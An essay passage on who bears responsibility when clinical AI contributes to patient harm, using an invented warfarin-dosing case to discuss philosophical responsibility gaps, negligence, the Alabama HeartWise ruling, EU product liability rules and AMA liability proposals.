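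One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use where no experienced pathologist is available. Its makers accepted more false alarms so that it would very rarely miss a cancer. A false alarm can cause a healthy patient great distress and expense. Matthias says we cannot justly blame the programmer, who did the best he could, if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. We also can't ask an expert to check each result, because the program is meant for places without one.

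This example gives the argument little support. The makers could not predict which patients would get false alarms, but they knew there would be some and chose to accept them. The makers and regulator of IDx-DR made a similar choice when they decided how many cases of eye disease it could miss. People who choose an error rate are responsible for that choice, even if it was reasonable and they deserve no blame.

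The second premise is also false of much clinical AI, because developers often freeze a model before anyone uses it. But another of Matthias's points still applies to frozen models. He says people can read and correct the rules in an older expert system, but cannot inspect what a neural network has learned. Its makers may therefore fail to foresee a kind of error, as could have happened with the pneumonia model if no readable rule had revealed the asthma pattern. His argument is most convincing for such errors.

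### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of at least four problems. An invented case helps separate them.

A woman of 70 takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding if the dose is too high. Her doctor adjusts the dose using a blood test called the INR, which measures how slowly blood clots, and aims for a result between 2 and 3. Last month her INR was 1.8, slightly low. Since then she has started an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin, and this morning her INR was 3.4. The hospital's record system sends last month's result to an AI tool, which recommends a higher dose. The doctor agrees, and a week later the patient has a brain bleed.

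| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse for not foreseeing the bleed |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the decision to those it affected | The doctor cannot tell the patient why the tool recommended more warfarin |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to citizens | A public hospital cannot account for the tool because a private company controls the information |
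| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able to act on it | The engineers who connected the tool to the records thought only about making it run |

The culpability gap is what people usually mean by "the responsibility gap". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that it is older than machine learning, since large organisations have long made decisions that many people contributed to and no one person was clearly to blame for. AI adds more contributors and makes their contributions harder to predict and explain.

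They think culpability gaps matter because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and because victims may be less likely to be compensated. They also worry, following the philosopher John Danaher, that victims may look for a scapegoat if nobody deserves their anger.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If a court orders the software company to pay the warfarin patient, she may still never learn why she got the wrong dose. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the hope that new liability rules alone will solve the problem "legal solutionism". They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of people and technology to respond to the relevant human reasons and capacities. In the warfarin case, this might mean having the tool show the date of each blood test and making somebody responsible for checking its connection to the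 records. They only sketch the proposal, so it is more useful for designing a service than for deciding who was to blame after an injury.

### Replies that deny the gap

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that a responsibility gap could arise only if AI had agency, or something close enough to it that the machine itself might sometimes be morally responsible. If AI is only a complex tool, we can divide responsibility as we do for other technology, with the designer responsible for its design and performance and the treating physician for acting on its output.

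This works well as a default, but it covers only part of the warfarin case. The tool may have worked as designed, and the doctor may have had no sign that the blood test was old. The mistake was in the hospital's connection between them. The reply also doesn't show that gaps require agency. Matthias's own example of a harm without a culprit involves a remotely controlled Mars vehicle, which nobody thinks is an agent. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The technician could not see the hole, and radio signals took 20 minutes to arrive.

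*The Start Button Problem* (2025) gives the example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. It argues that the commander still had control in the relevant sense, because he could have chosen not to activate the weapon. By the same reasoning, the doctor had control because she could have set the warfarin dose without the tool.

But this reply addresses only one of Matthias's two conditions, control. A doctor chooses to order a blood test, but we don't blame her if the laboratory mixes up the samples and she has no way to know. Her choice makes her responsible for the result only to the extent that she could have foreseen the error. The reply is stronger against someone who knew the risk, such as a manager who introduced the tool after hearing that it sometimes received old results.

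*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* claims that autonomous systems do not necessarily produce a responsibility gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Medicine offers some support for the second claim. If a patient has a severe allergic reaction to a drug she has never taken before, and her doctor prescribed it properly, people may regard the injury as bad luck. She can still get an explanation, and an insurer or the state can pay for her care. Having no one to blame is more troubling when someone could have prevented the harm with reasonable effort, but the way the decision was shared makes it impossible to find out who.

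Other philosophers want to replace the concept of a responsibility gap or to fill the gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and divides it into two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes "shared responsibilization" as a solution for opaque medical systems. If a hospital, a company and a doctor agreed before using the warfarin tool who would explain its errors and make amends for them, the patient would have someone to turn to even if none of them deserved blame. The agreement would help with accountability, but it would not by itself make any of them guilty of the harm.

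### When the nearest person takes the blame

In the warfarin case, the doctor may get too much blame, rather than everyone involved getting too little. Her name is on the prescription, and she is the only one of them the patient has met. The patient may never hear of the engineer who connected the tool to the records.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it. Several researchers, including some who wrote about the AI Clinician for sepsis, similarly warn that clinicians could become a "liability sink", bearing the legal cost of errors to which developers and hospitals also contributed.

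A rule that a human must make the final decision can expose clinicians to blame for software errors they had little chance of catching. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes that developers, health systems and clinicians share liability, but that a clinician always make the final decision. Experiments with planted errors suggest that clinicians miss many of a system's mistakes. If a reviewer has two minutes per case and can't see what information the software received, her approval does little to protect the patient, but everyone else involved can still blame her for the decision.

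The terms do not fit every clinician who gets the blame. If that morning's INR was on the doctor's screen next to the tool's advice, she had the knowledge and the control to prevent the injury. Calling her a crumple zone would excuse a real mistake. Whether the label fits depends on what she could have discovered with reasonable effort in the time she had.

### Negligence and the warfarin dose

A similar question arises in negligence law. In the United States and Britain, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and injured her as a result. A doctor clearly owes her patient this duty, so the dispute would be about whether a reasonably competent doctor would have raised the dose.

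Who answers for the harm depends on what the doctor could see in the record. If the current INR or the new antibiotic was easy to find, she would have trouble defending her decision, because doctors who prescribe warfarin know to check both. If the hospital's system displayed last month's result as if it were today's, a competent doctor might well have made the same mistake. The claim against her could then fail, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the company.

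The patient also has to show that the wrong dose caused the bleed, since warfarin can cause bleeding at the right dose too. Civil courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not. If r₀ is the risk of a bleed at the right dose and r₁ is the risk at the dose she took, the share of bleeds at the higher dose that would not have happened otherwise is roughly

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

Suppose, with made-up figures, that 2 in 1,000 similar patients bleed in a given period at the right dose and 6 in 1,000 at the higher one. The error then caused two thirds of the bleeds at the higher dose, which favours the patient. If the higher dose raised the risk only from 2 to 3 in 1,000, the share would be one third. She could then lose on the statistics alone, even though the error injured one in three of the patients who bled at the higher dose. Courts also consider evidence about the individual, and an INR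 of 6 when she arrived at the hospital would help her case.

AI can also make it riskier for a doctor to trust her own judgement. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in which American adults acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often when an AI program had flagged the abnormality than when the radiologist had used no AI. Participants who were also told how often the program raised false alarms were less likely to side with the patient.

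The participants judged short written cases, so real juries, which hear experts and deliberate, may behave differently. But a doctor who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to follow the software even when she thinks it is wrong. Telling jurors the false alarm rate seems fair, since a radiologist who followed every flag from a program with frequent false alarms would send many healthy people for unnecessary tests.

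### The Alabama ruling on a heart screening program

Few courts have ruled on who is liable when software contributes to a missed diagnosis. The Alabama Supreme Court did so in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, decided on 26 May 2023. The court describes software that applied fixed protocols to test results, and nothing in its description suggests a learned model. The case is still useful because a clinic, its doctors and a software company had each done part of the work.

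Joshua Sampson's father died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014. In August 2015 Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, that licensed a heart screening program from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran a series of tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees typed them into the company's software. The software classified each result as normal or abnormal, and no doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

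The report classified the ultrasound measurements of Sampson's left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, as normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died, and that he did not believe HeartWise had received them. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner at the clinic told him in effect that he was healthy. He collapsed and died less than three weeks later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

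His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for negligence, and accused HeartWise and the clinic of fraud. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial, but the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that decision.

The court upheld the ruling that HeartWise was not liable for negligence. Under the licence, the clinic had the final say over patient care, and HeartWise's job was to supply the software, enter the measurements correctly and send back the report. The court said that interpreting scans, diagnosing disease and referring patients to specialists "clearly belonged" to the doctors. HeartWise could have been at fault for typing in the wrong numbers or using inaccurate protocols, but Alicia Sampson had not alleged either and had no evidence of either. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the program negligently, but she had not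 made that claim in her original complaint, and her experts had not made it either. One of them, a cardiologist, said the program was meant for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.

The court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise. The company's brochure said its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for several heart conditions, but in the lawsuit HeartWise called its program a screening tool that did not diagnose. Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the HeartWise website before he made his appointment, and the court thought a jury could reasonably conclude that the website had helped persuade him. The court did not decide whether HeartWise's claims were false or had caused his death, because the company had not raised those points in the trial court. The fraud claim against the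 clinic failed because Sampson saw its sign and brochures only after he arrived.

The negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors also survived, but for a procedural reason. The trial court should not have dismissed them, because the clinic and doctors had never asked it to. The Alabama Supreme Court therefore did not decide whether the doctors had been negligent. Two justices would have let the dismissal stand because the widow had not objected to it in the trial court.

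Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, says the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence was important, but this summary does not mention the revived fraud claim or the lack of allegations about data entry and design. The court agreed with the widow that a mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. A better-prepared case against a software company might therefore succeed, even in Alabama and under a similar licence.

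Lawyers for the warfarin patient could learn from this to allege from the start that the company had designed the tool badly, for instance by letting it recommend a dose without checking the date of the blood test. They would need an expert to say so, and they would also want to read the company's advertising.

### Product liability and the new European rules

Under strict product liability, a patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This could help the warfarin patient, because it is hard to identify a careless act inside a company with hundreds of employees. However, US courts have not settled whether software on its own counts as a product for this purpose.

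The European Union's new Product Liability Directive classifies software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. A court can also presume the defect or its link to a patient's injury if technical complexity would make it excessively difficult for her to prove and she shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

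These rules address the opacity that worried Matthias. The patient doesn't need to explain how a neural network arrived at its dose, and the company can't defend itself just by saying that nobody can explain it. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post from the technology services company Cognizant, notes that drug and device companies also count as manufacturers when they build AI into devices, apps or patient support programmes.

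The directive does not make every wrong output a defect. People are not entitled to expect a diagnostic tool to be right every time, and a company can argue that its error rate was acceptable and that it disclosed the rate to users. In the warfarin case, the company could also argue that its tool gave correct advice for the blood test result it received. The patient's best answer would be that old results are a common problem in hospitals, so a safe tool should check when the test was done. A court that accepted this argument would hold the company responsible for foreseeing how hospitals would use its product.

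### What the hospital owes the patient

The hospital chose the tool and connected it to its records, so it could have tested whether current blood results reached the software. Employers are usually liable for their staff's negligence, so the hospital may have to pay if a doctor it employs was careless. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if managers knew about the old results and did nothing. Becker's Hospital Review suggests that health systems should answer for choosing tools carefully, validating them locally, fitting them into clinical work and training staff.

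The EU's AI Act turns some of these into legal duties. According to Cognizant, Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also report serious incidents to the maker and the authorities. The EU has postponed these duties, so European patients cannot yet rely on them.

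The logs could show who was at fault in the warfarin case. If they show that the tool received an INR of 1.8 with last month's date, the hospital's connection was faulty, and the tool also failed to check the date. If they show that it received 3.4 and still recommended a higher dose, the company has much more to explain. Without logs, the doctor's decision is the only one anyone can reconstruct, and that alone makes her likely to be blamed.

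| What the investigation finds | Who could most easily have prevented the injury | Probable basis for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The current INR was on the doctor's screen | Doctor | Negligence |
| The record system showed an old INR as current | Hospital, and whoever built the connection | Negligence |
| The tool received the current INR and the antibiotic but ignored them | Company | Product liability or negligent design |
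| The company had advertised that the tool always checks for drug interactions, and it does not | Company | Misrepresentation |

More than one of these can be true, and a court may then divide the compensation among several defendants. But fewer than one in ten countries had liability standards for AI errors in a November 2025 World Health Organization survey of its European region, cited by Becker's Hospital Review. American states have started to pass laws on related subjects. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that California now requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI tools.

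### What doctors, hospitals and manufacturers want

In the American Medical Association's annual survey, reported in its *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), 81 percent of physicians said they use AI in their practices. Physicians ranked clear liability rules as the most important regulatory measure for building their trust in AI.

In October 2026 the AMA published two non-binding documents on dividing responsibility for clinical AI. The first, a framework dated 13 October, covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, reports that the AMA would hold each participant accountable according to its authority, its control, its knowledge of the risks and its ability to prevent harm. The second, a brief that Muoio (2026) dates to 29 October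 in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that, in the AMA's view, nobody should rely on doctors to keep AI from harming patients when others control much of how it is built and introduced.

The October framework gives sensible answers in the warfarin case. The doctor would be accountable if she could see the current INR, and the hospital would be accountable if it controlled the faulty connection and knew the connection might fail. Applying the framework also doesn't require assuming that the person who signed the prescription had the most control over it.

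On 9 November the AMA's delegates went further and called for new laws. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that under these laws doctors would not be liable for choosing not to use an AI tool or for rejecting its advice. The AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product injures a patient. Bettelheim adds that physicians who used a tool as intended would be protected if it injured a patient, and that organisations would be responsible for harmful errors when they required its use. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance.

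Parts of this follow from the October framework. A doctor has less control over a tool when her hospital makes her use it. Protecting doctors who reject the tool's advice would reduce the pressure found in the experiment with mock jurors. The insurance requirement would also help patients, since a judgment against a small company is worth little if the company cannot pay.

But broad protection could conflict with the framework. Suppose the doctor used the warfarin tool as its maker intended but did not look at the INR on her screen. She had the knowledge and control to prevent the injury, and a law that protected her anyway would remove one reason for doctors to check. Much would depend on whether "as intended" includes checking the patient's record. The same conflict could arise if the law protected her when she rejected good advice without a good reason. A fair law could treat declining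 to follow software as not negligent in itself, but still hold her decision to the usual standard.

The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals would move costs from doctors to companies and hospitals. In June it also adopted policies stating that physician oversight is essential wherever AI is used in care. Doctors would therefore keep authority over decisions while bearing less of the liability for them. That arrangement is defensible if doctors pay for mistakes they could have caught and others pay for faults doctors could not have seen, but the AMA would have to accept doctors' liability for the mistakes they could have caught.

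Hospitals and manufacturers also prefer rules that leave monitoring to others. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance, because opaque systems make flaws hard to identify. This would save hospitals money, and it has some merit because a vendor can compare results from many hospitals. But the vendor may not notice that one hospital's records are sending old blood tests. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Less monitoring would save its members money but leave injured patients with less evidence.

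### Whether the software's understanding matters

Matthias sets aside the dispute over whether machines are really intelligent as "not relevant", because the responsibility gap concerns people's part in what happened. His conditions for responsibility are about what those people knew and controlled. The four gaps of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise concern what people can foresee, explain and prevent. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* comes closest to making the machine's nature decisive, since it holds that a gap would require something like agency. But agency is not the same as biomedical understanding, and a program could model blood clotting correctly without being open to blame.

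The legal tests also don't depend on whether the software understands medicine. Negligence depends on what a reasonable doctor, hospital or company would have done. Product liability depends on the safety people were entitled to expect, and the surviving claim against HeartWise depends on what the company told its customers.

Whether software understands medicine can still matter as evidence when a court judges what its maker knew or promised. If the maker of the warfarin tool knew from its own tests that the software ignored drug interactions, it knew of a danger and should have corrected it or warned users. If the company advertised that the software "understands" each patient's condition, a court might have to decide whether that was a factual claim that a hospital could reasonably rely on.

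People who hold that whoever decides about a patient must be able to answer for the decision may find these tests incomplete, because a court can award compensation without finding anyone who understood the reasons for the dose. Some lawyers have proposed giving AI systems legal personality, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention among possible legal reforms. The software would not need to understand anything to have that status, since companies already have it without having minds. Legal personality would do little for the warfarin patient unless the law required someone to give the software money or insurance from which to pay her.
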